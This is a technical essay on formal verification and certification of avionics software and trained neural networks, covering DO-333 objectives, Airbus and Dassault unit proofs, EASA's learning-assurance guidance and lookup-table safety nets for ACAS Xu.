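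One reason is that a proof about a single function does not cover mismatches between functions. If the code that calls the limiter supplies the command in radians, the limiter still works as proved, but the elevator hardly moves. Souyris and colleagues call such errors "design bugs" and confirm that proving individual functions does not catch them. In 2009 they were working on proofs that cover groups of functions, but no cost-effective method could prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements.

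Another reason to keep testing is that a proof assumes the processor and memory work as specified. Manufacturers often develop the computer and the software for a new aircraft at the same time. Souyris and colleagues point out that large test campaigns on the real computer also find hardware defects, so cutting them too far could leave some of those defects undetected.

Some properties of the executable do not need tests, because tools can analyse the binary code directly. Airbus uses such tools to compute upper bounds on running time and memory use. A test can only measure the running times that occur during the test, whereas a sound analysis also covers the worst case.

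Moy, who manages SPARK at the company that develops it, lists the objectives for which a SPARK proof can be the main evidence. The objective numbers are those in DO-333, and the last column shows how each objective applies to the limiter.

| Objectives | Subject | Evidence for the limiter |
|---|---|---|
| FM.A-4: 2, 4, 5 | Low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and verifiable, and conform to standards | The contract, in a formal notation |
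| FM.A-5: 1 to 6 | Source code complies with the low-level requirements and architecture, is traceable to the requirements and has no run-time errors | The proof of the contract and the dataflow analysis |
| FM.A-6: 3, 4 | The executable complies with the low-level requirements and is robust to abnormal inputs | The same proof, plus property preservation |
| FM.A-7: 5 to 8 | The four substitutes for structural coverage | Proofs, dataflow analysis and manual review |

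The list does not include compliance with high-level requirements. A proof also cannot justify a requirement that developers added themselves during design. Brown and colleagues leave that justification to review.

### Airbus

Airbus began replacing unit tests with proofs in 2002, almost ten years before DO-333. *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software* (Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris, 2006) describes the first use, which was on a critical application for the A380 airliner. Airbus later used the method, called unit proof, on parts of the critical software of the A400M military transport and the A350. Because DO-178B was in force, Airbus had to negotiate unit proof with the authorities as an alternative method.

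An engineer writes the low-level requirements of each C function as a contract, then writes the function, and a tool tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract. Airbus meets the completeness and dataflow objectives with a mixture of tools and manual checks, and finds unreachable code by a separate manual review. It wrote its high-level requirements in ordinary language, so it verified those by testing. Moy and Ledinot report, without giving figures, that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically when the software changes.

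Brahmi and colleagues give figures for the newer process, which Airbus was using on two medium-sized projects in 2018. Engineers could verify about 90% of the code by unit proof, and about 90% of the proofs were automatic once an engineer had supplied the loop invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a loop repeats. Airbus had not reached its target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. The team expected a productivity gain of 50% but had no definite measurements.

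### Dassault

Dassault-Aviation has used proofs experimentally since 2004 to show that flight-control software for its Falcon business jets is robust to abnormal inputs. A tool generates the C code from graphical models, and the analysed units average about 50,000 lines. Dassault tries to prove a few hundred assertions, 90% of which only require a value to stay within a range. Abstract interpretation proves about 85% of the assertions, taking floating-point rounding into account, and deductive methods prove the rest.

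Setting up the analysis takes an expert about a month. The manual analysis it replaces also took about a month, but engineers had to repeat it for every release, so the proofs save time only from the second release onwards. Manual analysis is the baseline because Dassault had never tested these properties. It had judged that designing tests to break internal assertions would be costly and inconclusive.

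### NASA's case studies

NASA commissioned worked examples in 2012 because it expected developers to need more guidance than DO-333 provides. In *Formal methods case studies for DO-333*, Cofer and Miller (2014) applied the three classes of analysis to a flight guidance system with two channels. They used theorem proving for the synchronisation of the channels, model checking for the logic that selects flight modes, and abstract interpretation for the source code of the control laws. According to NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* page, the material does not represent a complete certification effort. The examples show what the evidence could look like, but no authority had to accept it.

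### Use and revision of the supplement

In February 2017, more than five years after RTCA published DO-333, Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using it. He attributed this to the lack of a general consensus about how to apply it. Airbus did the A380 work under the older rules, so that work doesn't contradict him. Published experience therefore shows that authorities have accepted proofs in place of unit tests, but it gives much less evidence of how they apply the text of DO-333.

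The 2011 edition of RTCA's DO-333 is still current. Its European equivalent is ED-216, EUROCAE's *Formal methods supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012). According to its terms of reference (RTCA, *SC 240 TOR*, 2024), the work of RTCA's software committee covered only one new supplement, on commercial and open-source software and on evidence from past service. The FAA (2025) lists that supplement as DO-395 and says it may lead to a revision of the advisory circular that recognises DO-178C. A forum run by RTCA and EUROCAE has released topic papers on DO-333, but they are not official policy.

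## Which DO-333 objectives a trained network can meet

A developer who puts a neural network in an aircraft has to show that the code on the aircraft computes the trained network and that this network does what the aircraft function needs. Correct code can still run a network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway. The proof methods that Airbus uses for C functions apply to the code almost unchanged. We rely on published accounts of DO-333, not an FAA or EASA ruling, to infer how its objectives apply to the learned function itself.

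### Proving the inference code

The C code for a dense layer with ReLU is short:

```c
void layer(const float W[M][N], const float b[M],
           const float x[N], float h[M]) {
    for (int i = 0; i < M; i++) {
        float s = b[i];
        for (int j = 0; j < N; j++)
            s = s + W[i][j] * x[j];
        h[i] = s > 0 ? s : 0;
    }
}
```

Its contract is that, for every unit $i$,

$$h_i = \max\Big(0,\ b_i + \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j\Big).$$

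To prove this, a tool such as Frama-C needs the loop invariant that after $j$ passes through the inner loop, `s` holds the bias plus the first $j$ products. This is true before the first pass, and each pass adds one product, so after $N$ passes `s` holds the whole sum.

The contract does not mention any particular weights, so one proof covers every layer of this type, even after retraining. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) point out in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that training changes values in memory, not the code. Developers still have to show that the weights on the aircraft are the ones that training produced, which they can do by comparing the files.

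The proof treats floating-point numbers as real numbers, as Airbus's unit proofs do, so other analyses have to bound the rounding error and rule out overflow. CompCert can then compile the code, but its correctness proof applies only if the source has no undefined behaviour, meaning operations the C standard does not define, such as reading past the end of an array. In the combination of tools that Urban and Miné describe, Astrée checks for such operations.

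The remaining question is what the code should be traced to. Aravantinos and Diehl quote DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements as requirements from which programmers can write the source code "without further information". A complete list of layers, weights and operations seems to fit that definition. If an authority agreed, a developer could verify the inference code as they would any other C code. The difficulty would then lie in meeting another objective, which requires the low-level requirements to comply with the high-level ones.

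### ACETONE

*ACETONE* (2022), short for "Avionics C code generator for Neural Networks", describes a program that generates C code of this kind from a trained feed-forward network. According to ISAE-SUPAERO, the thesis behind it begins by defining each type of layer as a mathematical function. The generated code is simple enough for the OTAWA tool to compute an upper limit on its running time.

ACETONE argues that the code preserves the network's meaning because it performs the operations in the network's description and its outputs are very close to those of the training software. A machine-checked proof of the contract above would be stronger evidence because it would cover every input.

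The original program used only one processor core, which may be too slow for larger networks. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, distribute the layers over several cores. They leave each layer's C code unchanged, so a proof about a layer should remain valid, but the new code that synchronises the cores needs its own verification. Cores that share memory also slow each other down. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues add a margin to every computed running time to cover this, rather than analysing it precisely, so the time limit is only as reliable as that margin. They target small and medium-sized networks because aviation is not yet ready to use dedicated accelerators and the board's memory limits network size.

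### Comparing the trained and deployed networks

In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) ask what the deployed code has to reproduce. They distinguish four levels of description, each adding detail to the one before.

| Level | What the description specifies |
|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical formulas |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result does not fit in it |
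| SL2 | The order of all operations, and the approximations used for functions such as exp |
| SL3 | The registers and instructions that carry out each operation |

The inner loop of `layer` fixes the order of the additions, which is an SL2 detail. But some processors have an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding, and the value of `s` can depend on whether the compiler uses it. Only SL3 settles this, and the outputs match those of the training software bit for bit only at SL3.

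Developers often exchange networks in the ONNX format. Valot and colleagues find that ONNX sometimes omits critical details even at SL0 and does not reach SL1. A working group has started developing a stricter version for safety-related uses.

Matching the trained network's outputs bit for bit takes a lot of work, so Valot and colleagues derive a tolerance from the accuracy requirements. One of their networks, from Airbus Helicopters, estimates an aircraft's weight. Its largest error on 4,288 test samples was 0.55 and the limit was 1.0, so the deployed code could add about 0.44 and still meet that requirement. They also derived tolerances from seven other accuracy measures. The strictest tolerance, 0.008, came from R², which compares the mean squared error with the variance of the true values. On an embedded PowerPC processor, the deployed code's outputs differed from the trained network's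 by at most $7 \times 10^{-7}$. For a second network, which computes loads on the aircraft, code from ACETONE had the same maximum difference, against a tolerance of 0.015.

The formula for the R² tolerance is unsound, though. It uses the average signed error, in which positive and negative errors cancel. Suppose two predictions are wrong by +1 and −1, so their average error is zero, and rounding makes each error larger by $\varepsilon$. The mean squared error rises by $2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2$, but the formula gives only $\varepsilon^2$. Using the average size of the errors fixes the problem and reduces both tolerances to roughly 0.003, and the PowerPC code is still well within them.

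These differences were also measured on test data, so other inputs could produce larger ones. Valot and colleagues leave a sound proof of the tolerance to future work. Murray's rounding bounds could provide one for dense ReLU networks, but they do not cover the weight estimator, which uses a different type of layer. None of the C code generators that Valot and colleagues considered supported that layer either, so they rebuilt the network by hand in SCADE, a modelling tool with its own code generator.

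### Two meanings of robustness

DO-178C requires software to be robust, meaning that it responds correctly to abnormal inputs. A robustness certificate concerns small changes to an input that may be normal. Cofer (2023) separates these two meanings in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. He uses "stability" for the effect of small disturbances and "robustness" for inputs near the edge of the operational design domain (the conditions under which the network is meant to work), which he compares with the abnormal inputs in DO-178C tests.

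Suppose a faulty camera delivers one pixel as NaN. In `layer`, any product with NaN is NaN, even if the weight is zero, so `s` is NaN for every unit. The comparison `s > 0` is then false, and every unit outputs 0. The rest of the network computes its scores from these zeros, so it makes the same decision whatever the other pixels are. The scores look normal, and if the margin is large enough, the Dafny certifier issues a certificate, because it reads only the scores. Its theorem does not apply to this image, since NaN is not a real number.

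The system should presumably reject the image and report a fault. A few lines of ordinary code can do this before the image reaches the network, and developers can prove those lines correct in the usual way.

No such check would catch a camera that freezes and keeps sending an image from ten seconds ago. Every pixel has a legal value and the certificate for that image is still valid, so the decision is stable but out of date. Detecting the fault requires comparing the image with earlier ones or with data from another sensor.

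In the other direction, tests with abnormal inputs would not reveal an adversarial example, so developers need separate evidence for each meaning of robustness.

### What a certificate contributes to each objective

A detector that decides whether an image shows a runway is a useful test case, because its purpose is easy to state in English.

The evidence for a certificate is strongest on **soundness**. The margin theorem is true, a certification program for dense ReLU networks has been machine-checked, and the repaired check accounts for rounding. A developer would still have to qualify the certifier as a tool. The evidence is weaker for large networks such as LipNeXt, whose certification code nobody has proved correct.

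The developer also has to justify every **assumption**. The certificate covers only disturbances no larger than $\varepsilon$, so the developer must show that real disturbances are that small. Random camera noise with a standard deviation of one grey level moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.22 in Euclidean distance. The standard certification radius for that dataset is 0.14, so even this slight noise would usually move the image beyond that radius. Rain or a low sun changes an image far more than this noise does.

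**Conservative formalisation** is harder. The English requirement is that the detector shall report a runway when one is visible. A formal requirement that the decision stays the same within the ball does not represent this, since a detector that always answers "no runway" satisfies it. It can represent a different requirement, that disturbances up to a stated size shall not change the decision. The developer could add that requirement and claim credit for proving it, but the original would remain unproved. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model* notes that most research on proofs for learned models concerns robustness at single inputs. Goodloe's explanation, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, is that robustness is one of the few properties of these networks that anyone can state precisely enough to check.

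For **completeness of the requirements**, developers must specify an output for every input condition. "Runway visible" and "no runway visible" together cover every image, but nobody can write either condition as a formula over pixels. The certificate does not help with this. Falling back on structural coverage, as the draft of DO-333 required, would not help either, because a few images exercise nearly all of the code. Some researchers instead count how many of the network's units the tests activate, but Goodloe considers this measure easy to satisfy and not very meaningful.

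**Dataflow** analysis works well on the code, because each layer reads only its weights and the previous layer's values. But every pixel can influence the decision by design, so the analysis cannot show whether the detector relies on the runway or on the grass beside it. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing one pixel of a greyscale image moves the image by at most 1, so a certificate with a radius above 1 proves that no single-pixel change can alter the decision. This rules out a backdoor triggered by one pixel, at least for that image.

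**Extraneous code** is easy to find in the program that runs a network, because the program is only a few loops. But the search is meant to find unintended functions, and in a network these would be in the weights. An unwanted behaviour uses the same multiplications as everything else, so a search for unreached code would not find it.

**Traceability** runs into the same problem, because no single weight exists to meet a particular requirement. Cofer calls the traceability objectives irrelevant to learned models for this reason. Aravantinos and Diehl propose that developers instead trace the trained weights to the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Developers would also divide the operating conditions into parts and trace each training example to one of them. For a runway detector, one part might be wet runways at dusk. This could reveal that nobody collected such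 images, but it would not show that the network learned the right thing from the images they did collect. Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 by construction allow one conventional trace, from their orthogonal layers to a stability requirement.

A trained network can meet the **property preservation** objective if its certificate allows for rounding and the compiled code follows the arithmetic assumed in that allowance. This is much easier to show with generated C code than with a general machine-learning library.

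### The missing-specification argument

The problems with formalisation and completeness suggest a broader argument that DO-333 cannot cover a learned function at all:

1. DO-333 gives credit for proving that software meets its requirements.
2. The training data define a learned function.
3. A learned function therefore has no complete set of requirements.
4. DO-333 therefore cannot give credit for it.

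Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) come close to this position in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, writing that DO-178C has no clear approach for components developed and qualified using data. The FAA sponsored their report, but it carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

Formal proof can earn a trained network only partial credit under DO-333. Developers can prove the absence of run-time errors without specifying what the software is for, and they can prove a stability requirement if one is added. A requirement such as "detect at least 99% of visible runways" is also legitimate, but a proof about the network alone cannot show that a detector meets it, because the detection rate depends on how often each kind of image occurs.

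Goodloe states the premise about data as "the data is the algorithm". This describes where the weights come from. Once training ends, the weights define the function, and the requirements for that function can come from somewhere else. For example, we could check a network trained to sort three numbers against the definition of sorting.

So a network trained on data does not necessarily lack requirements. Goodloe gives the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu as an example. Engineers know how to build such systems conventionally, so they can write precise specifications for a network that does the same job. According to Cofer, for some simple aviation functions a network would replace an existing solution only to save memory or computing time, and the existing solution can serve as the specification.

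For perception, the step does seem valid at present. Goodloe asks what could specify a hummingbird, other than many gigabytes of pictures. Aravantinos and Diehl add that engineers turn to neural networks precisely when they have failed to break the problem down themselves.

One possible solution is to specify scenes instead of pixels. A developer could use a program that renders images to state a formal requirement: for every aircraft position and weather setting in a given range, the detector shall find the runway in the rendered image. Cofer raises a similar idea as a way to measure whether training data are complete. But the developer would have to show that the rendered images include everything a real camera might record, such as tyre marks, snow or a bird, which is again the problem of conservative representation. Goodloe hopes that mathematicians will learn to extract checkable properties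 from the data itself, but he describes this as basic research.

The argument therefore better supports a narrower conclusion, that a developer cannot meet DO-333's completeness objective for a function specified only by a set of examples. This is also an inference, and an authority might accept other evidence in place of completeness.

Developers can also move the requirement to another component. The limiter from the previous section, with its NaN check, keeps the elevator command between −20 and 20 degrees even when a neural network computes it. The proof of the limiter earns the usual certification credit and does not depend on the network, but it does not show that a command within that range, such as 15 degrees, is correct.

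### When the specification is a table

For example, a Lipschitz constant can help prove a complete requirement for a network that replaces a lookup table. Let $g(x)$ be the table's value at input $x$, interpolated between entries, and $f(x)$ the network's output. The requirement is that they never differ by more than 0.05.

Suppose $f$ has the Lipschitz constant $L$, $g$ has the constant $K$, and engineers compare the two at a grid of points. The largest difference they find is $e$, and every possible input lies within distance $\delta$ of some grid point $z$. Then, for every input $x$,

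$$\begin{aligned}
|f(x) - g(x)| &\le |f(x) - f(z)| + |f(z) - g(z)| + |g(z) - g(x)| \\
&\le e + (L + K)\,\delta.
\end{aligned}$$

If both constants are 2 in the maximum norm and $e$ is 0.01, the requirement holds for $\delta = 0.01$. With inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1, this takes 50 grid points per input. Two inputs need 2,500 points and five need about 310 million, which a computer can check. The result covers every input in the domain, apart from a small allowance for rounding. Cofer's list of methods for simple networks includes both testing the input domain at high resolution and using gradients to bound the output between data points.

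A loose bound on $L$ greatly increases the number of grid points to check. If the computed bound is 100 instead of 2, five inputs need about $3 \times 10^{15}$ points. The number of inputs matters even more. With 20 inputs and the original constants, the grid has about $10^{34}$ points, so the method cannot work for images.

The check must also change if the table contains advisories, such as "turn left", instead of numbers. A margin check at the centre of a grid cell can prove that the network gives the table's advisory throughout the cell. But neighbouring cells with different advisories share an edge, where the network cannot give both, so at least one of the two checks must fail. Engineers could allow either advisory near such edges, or keep the original table for the cells that fail.

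Other requirements, such as monotonicity, need a different kind of proof. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, lists monotonicity among the properties required of surrogate networks, which stand in for an existing calculation. It means, for example, that raising a particular input must never lower the output. A Lipschitz constant cannot prove this because it limits how steep a slope is but not its direction. Monotonicity can instead be proved with intervals that bound the derivatives. For the toy network with inputs $p$ and $q$, the margin's derivative with respect to $q$ lies between −6 and −2 close to $(0.6, 0.5)$, so the margin always falls there as $q$ rises.

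A solver can also find faults that a stability check would miss. Cofer reports that Marabou proved that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turns the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. Marabou also found that the network does not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, a mistake that could be stable under small disturbances.

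The table compares a network of this kind with the runway detector. The entries are inferences from the objectives, and no authority has endorsed them.

| Objective | Network that replaces a table of a few inputs | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Sound analysis | Achievable | Achievable for dense ReLU networks |
| Justified assumptions | Ranges of a few sensor values | A limit on how weather, light and the camera change an image |
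| Conservative formal requirement | Maximum difference from the table | Only for added requirements such as stability |
| Proof for every input | Grid check with a Lipschitz constant | Only inside the certified balls |
| Complete requirements | The table and its interpolation rule | No known formulation |
| Traceability | Code to network description, outputs to table | Weights to data and training settings |
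| Property preservation | As for other C code, plus a rounding bound | The same, but the rounding bound may be too loose |

Cofer, an engineer at the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace rather than a regulator, proposes allowing networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs even at Level A, if developers can justify the absence of unintended behaviour. He does not expect complex networks, such as those for vision, to be able to meet the objectives yet.

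### What certificates at test points leave unproved

Suppose a runway detector classifies all 10,000 test images correctly, and a sound certifier proves that its classification does not change within a small ball around each image. The detector is then correct throughout those balls, provided the true label is also constant within each ball. But an image from the next landing approach will almost certainly lie outside all of them, so any conclusion about it has to be statistical.

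If images in flight came independently from the same source as the test images, 10,000 tests without an error would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 1,800 in the last minute of an approach, so an error rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean about one error in every two approaches.

The conditions for this estimate are also hard to meet. Successive images are far from independent, so one unusual patch of light could cause a long run of errors. Images from an airport missing from the test set come from a different distribution than the test images. Certificates do not remove either problem.

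*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists representative and complete data among the evidence that a NASA team considers necessary. It does not specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

The aircraft could instead run the margin check on every image in flight, but passing the check shows only that the decision is stable, not that it is correct. Goodloe makes the same distinction for run-time monitoring in general, noting that a monitor can check that an aircraft stays inside a defined area, but not that a classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. If the check fails, the detector can abstain, but the system requirements must then specify what the aircraft does without its answer.

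## Aviation's rules for machine learning and the trials made so far

DO-178C and DO-333 cover how to show that software meets its requirements, but not how to show that a network learned the right behaviour from its data. EASA is drafting rules to fill this gap, the FAA has published a roadmap, and the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard. A few teams have tried formal methods on aviation networks or built systems that still work when the network is wrong.

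### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper is organised around learning assurance, the planned evidence that a trained model works as intended, including on new inputs and in difficult conditions.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which goes down from the system requirements to the code and back up through the tests at each level. EASA's version joins two Vs into a W. The first V produces a trained model, and the second turns it into something that runs on the aircraft. For a runway detector, the process would go roughly as follows:

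1. The developers write the detector's requirements and define its operational design domain, such as the distances, light and weather in which it has to work.
2. They collect and label images, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose a type of network, train it and adjust the settings using the validation set.
4. They measure the trained model's performance on the test set and check its stability and robustness.
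5. They convert the model for the aircraft's computer, which gives what EASA calls the inference model.
6. They repeat the checks on the inference model and show that the conversion preserved the trained model's properties.
7. They confirm that the data and the checks covered the whole operational design domain, then verify the detector as part of the complete system.

For the software in the fifth step, EASA expects developers to follow its existing guidance, which recognises DO-178C, so a proof of the inference code remains useful. GPUs would need new guidance, partly because their timing is hard to predict. EASA also does not accept networks that keep learning in service. This suits formal proof, because a proof covers only one set of weights.

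One of the hardest objectives is LM-04, which asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may do in operation than in training. Statistical learning theory offers such limits. One that EASA quotes says that, with probability $1 - \delta$, the gap between the two error rates is less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that this type of model could label in every possible way. If $d$ is 100,000, which is modest for a neural network, and $n$ is a million, the formula gives a gap of 55 percentage points at 95% confidence, which is too large to be useful. Reducing it to one point would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges the problem and suggests limits based on a large, separate test set instead.

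Another objective, LM-16, includes measuring performance for all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. If developers divide each of ten parameters into four ranges, they have 720 pairs of ranges to cover, compared with about a million combinations of all ten parameters. Covering the pairs is practical, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as a wet runway, a low sun and a steep approach.

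### The stability and robustness objectives

EASA separates stability under sensor noise from robustness in adverse conditions, much as Cofer does. The relevant objectives are these:

| Objective | What the developer has to verify | Formal methods in Issue 02 |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | Small changes in the training data or the starting weights do not make training unstable | Not mentioned |
| LM-12 | The trained model is stable throughout the operational design domain | Not mentioned |
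| LM-13 | The trained model is robust in adverse conditions, including adversarial inputs and inputs from outside the domain | "Promising", but limited to local evaluations |
| IMP-06 | Conversion and optimisation have not damaged the model's properties | Expected to be necessary, or another specific method |
| IMP-09 | The inference model is stable throughout the domain | Not mentioned |
| IMP-10 | The inference model is robust in adverse conditions | Not mentioned |

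For LM-13, EASA suggests using an optimisation solver to search for adversarial inputs, then adding them to the training data. This is a weaker use of formal methods than a robustness certificate, because retraining on the inputs the solver finds does not show that no others remain.

A Lipschitz certificate fits LM-12 and IMP-09 more naturally, although the table has no entry for formal methods for those objectives. EASA wants the size of the disturbances to reflect the operational design domain, so developers would have to choose $\varepsilon$ from measurements of the real sensor, not from what the certifier can handle. They would also have to cover the whole domain, which is practical for a few numerical inputs but not for images. Certificates do not help with LM-11, which concerns the training procedure rather than a single trained network.

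IMP-06 is the counterpart of property preservation in DO-333. Issue 02 lists Winograd convolution as a possible optimisation at this stage, provided it does not change the model's behaviour beyond an agreed tolerance. Winograd was the method most vulnerable to Jia and Rinard's rounding attacks, so running the same test images before and after the change would be weak evidence that behaviour is preserved. A proven bound on the implementation's rounding error would be much stronger evidence.

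### What is binding in late 2026

The objectives in Issue 02 are not binding. EASA describes them as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and says that following them does not guarantee approval. EASA may still refer to them in a Certification Review Item, a document it uses to settle questions in a particular certification project.

EASA published a successor, Proposed Issue 03, on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). It also renumbers the objectives. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) matches LM-12 and LM-13 to SU-LM-12 and SU-LM-13 in the draft, and reports that IMP-09 and IMP-10 become a single objective.

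The binding rules are supposed to come from rulemaking task RMT.0742. Its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and divide it into four parts. EASA first writes a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation, then guidance on complying with it. Next, it adapts the rules for the aviation domains named in Article 108 of the EU's AI Act, and finally those for other domains such as aerodromes. The list of rules to amend has 17 entries, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

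The first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, appeared on 10 November 2025 with draft specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal is meant to connect these specifications to the existing aviation rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026. EASA's status paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) lists the first proposal and Proposed Issue 03, but no second proposal or adopted specifications.

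SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 are writing the joint standard, known as AS6983 or ARP6983, and in Europe as ED-324. In the outline that Cofer presented in 2023, developers train a model, verify its generalisation, stability and robustness, implement it by traditional methods and show that the implementation preserves its properties. This is close to EASA's W-shaped process, and EASA expects to refine its own guidance as the standard progresses. Christensen and colleagues still called the standard "forthcoming" in 2026. After publication, an authority would still have to recognise it as an accepted means of compliance, as the FAA and EASA did with DO-178C.

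Christensen and colleagues cite the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024 as the FAA's initial guidance. A roadmap sets a direction, but an applicant cannot show compliance with it as one can with DO-178C.

Outside aviation, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023 describes how to choose and apply formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a regulator or contract requires it.

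| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 | Binding law, with obligations phased in |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance; EASA may use it in individual projects |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications |
| SAE/EUROCAE ARP6983/ED-324 | Still "forthcoming" in a 2026 study | Voluntary industry standard in preparation |
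| FAA roadmap | July 2024 | Plan |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | 2023 | Voluntary standard, not specific to aviation |

A developer who wants to certify a neural network today therefore has to agree with the authority on much of the evidence case by case. Airbus was in a similar position when it negotiated credit for its first unit proofs under DO-178B.

### ForMuLA

EASA had already examined formal methods for learned models in ForMuLA (*Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*), a joint project with Collins Aerospace that reported in April 2023. EASA describes the test case as a deep network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. Cofer, of Collins, notes that the estimator is also a benchmark in VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that verify neural networks.

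The team used statistical methods to check the quality of the data, and formal methods to check the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity. It also assessed how well the tools scaled.

Stability is simpler to state for this network than for a classifier, because the output is a number and there is no decision boundary. The requirement is that a disturbance of at most $\varepsilon$ in the readings changes the estimate by at most some amount $t$:

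$$\|u - v\| \le \varepsilon \implies |f(u) - f(v)| \le t.$$

If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, an input error of at most $\varepsilon$ changes its estimate by at most $L\varepsilon$, so the change stays within a tolerance $t$ whenever $L\varepsilon \le t$. For example, if readings scaled from 0 to 1 can be off by 0.05 and the estimate may change by at most 10 hours, any constant up to 200 hours per unit is small enough. This condition involves no margin, so a global constant proves the bound for every input at once, which a classifier's margin check cannot do.

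Monotonicity would mean, for instance, that a reading that indicates more wear never increases the estimated life. Neither property makes the estimates accurate.

EASA and Collins concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, and that they can serve key objectives in the concept paper. The report deliberately does not recommend a tool. EASA's summary lists scalability as the main obstacle and says that models with high-dimensional inputs need more research. The work therefore supports using formal methods on networks that process a modest number of sensor readings, but provides much less support for using them on a runway detector that processes images.

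### MLEAP

ForMuLA contributed to MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), an EU-funded research project that ran from May 2022 to May 2024. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out for EASA. One of its three technical tasks was to find methods and tools for verifying robustness and stability. The other two dealt with data completeness and generalisation.

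EASA says that for each task the consortium surveyed existing methods, tried the promising ones on toy problems and then applied them to aviation cases. The three cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, using ACAS Xu to avoid collisions between drones, and using a camera to inspect aircraft for damage. A small disturbance is much easier to define for ACAS Xu, which receives a few physical quantities such as distance and heading, than for speech, where two recordings of the same sentence by different speakers can be far apart as lists of numbers.

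MLEAP ended with a proposed development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice. EASA (2024) says the project assessed "some methods and tools", that its early findings went into Issue 02, and that the final report would support RMT.0742. But the project has not led to a list of methods that EASA accepts. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note that regulators still give no guidance on which tools and methods developers should use for objectives of this kind. A developer who offers a Lipschitz certificate as evidence of robustness would have to justify the method as well as the result.

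### Replacing a table and keeping the exceptions

When a neural network replaces a lookup table, engineers can avoid proving the whole network correct. They find every input where the network's output differs from the table's, store the table's answers for those inputs and check the stored answers before using the network. The combined system always matches the table, however inaccurate the network is.

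Collision avoidance is an obvious use for neural networks. The table for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu still takes up more than 2 GB after engineers cut it down by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory.

Damour and colleagues built a hybrid of this kind in 2021. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, they divided the input space into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid. For each box, they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table. They first used DeepPoly, a fast bound propagation method, then ran the slower solvers Reluplex and Planet on the boxes that remained undecided. If no tool could prove consistency for a box, they added its table entries to the stored set. At run time, a small check module looks up the input in that set before using the network.

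They tested the design on part of the problem, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the time to closest approach set to zero. Even this part had 304,000 boxes. One set of networks took up about 122 MB, agreed with the table 95.4% of the time and needed only 162 kB for the exceptions. A second set took up 218 MB, agreed 95.8% of the time and needed 39 kB for exceptions.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) call the combination of network and stored exceptions a safety net. They built one for HCAS, which gives turning advice, and one for VCAS, which gives advice to climb or descend. Both systems are simplified open-source versions of ACAS X. The researchers ran the networks on every grid point and stored each wrong answer, rather than proving anything about boxes.

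| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, each with 3 hidden layers of 100 units | 9, each with 5 hidden layers of 100 units |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |
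| Time per advisory on its processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

They tried several designs before settling on these. ReLU left fewer exceptions than two newer activation functions. Training the network to pick the best advisory also left fewer exceptions than training it to reproduce the table's numerical score for each one. Making the networks wider than about 100 units brought little further gain.

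### What the safety net guarantees

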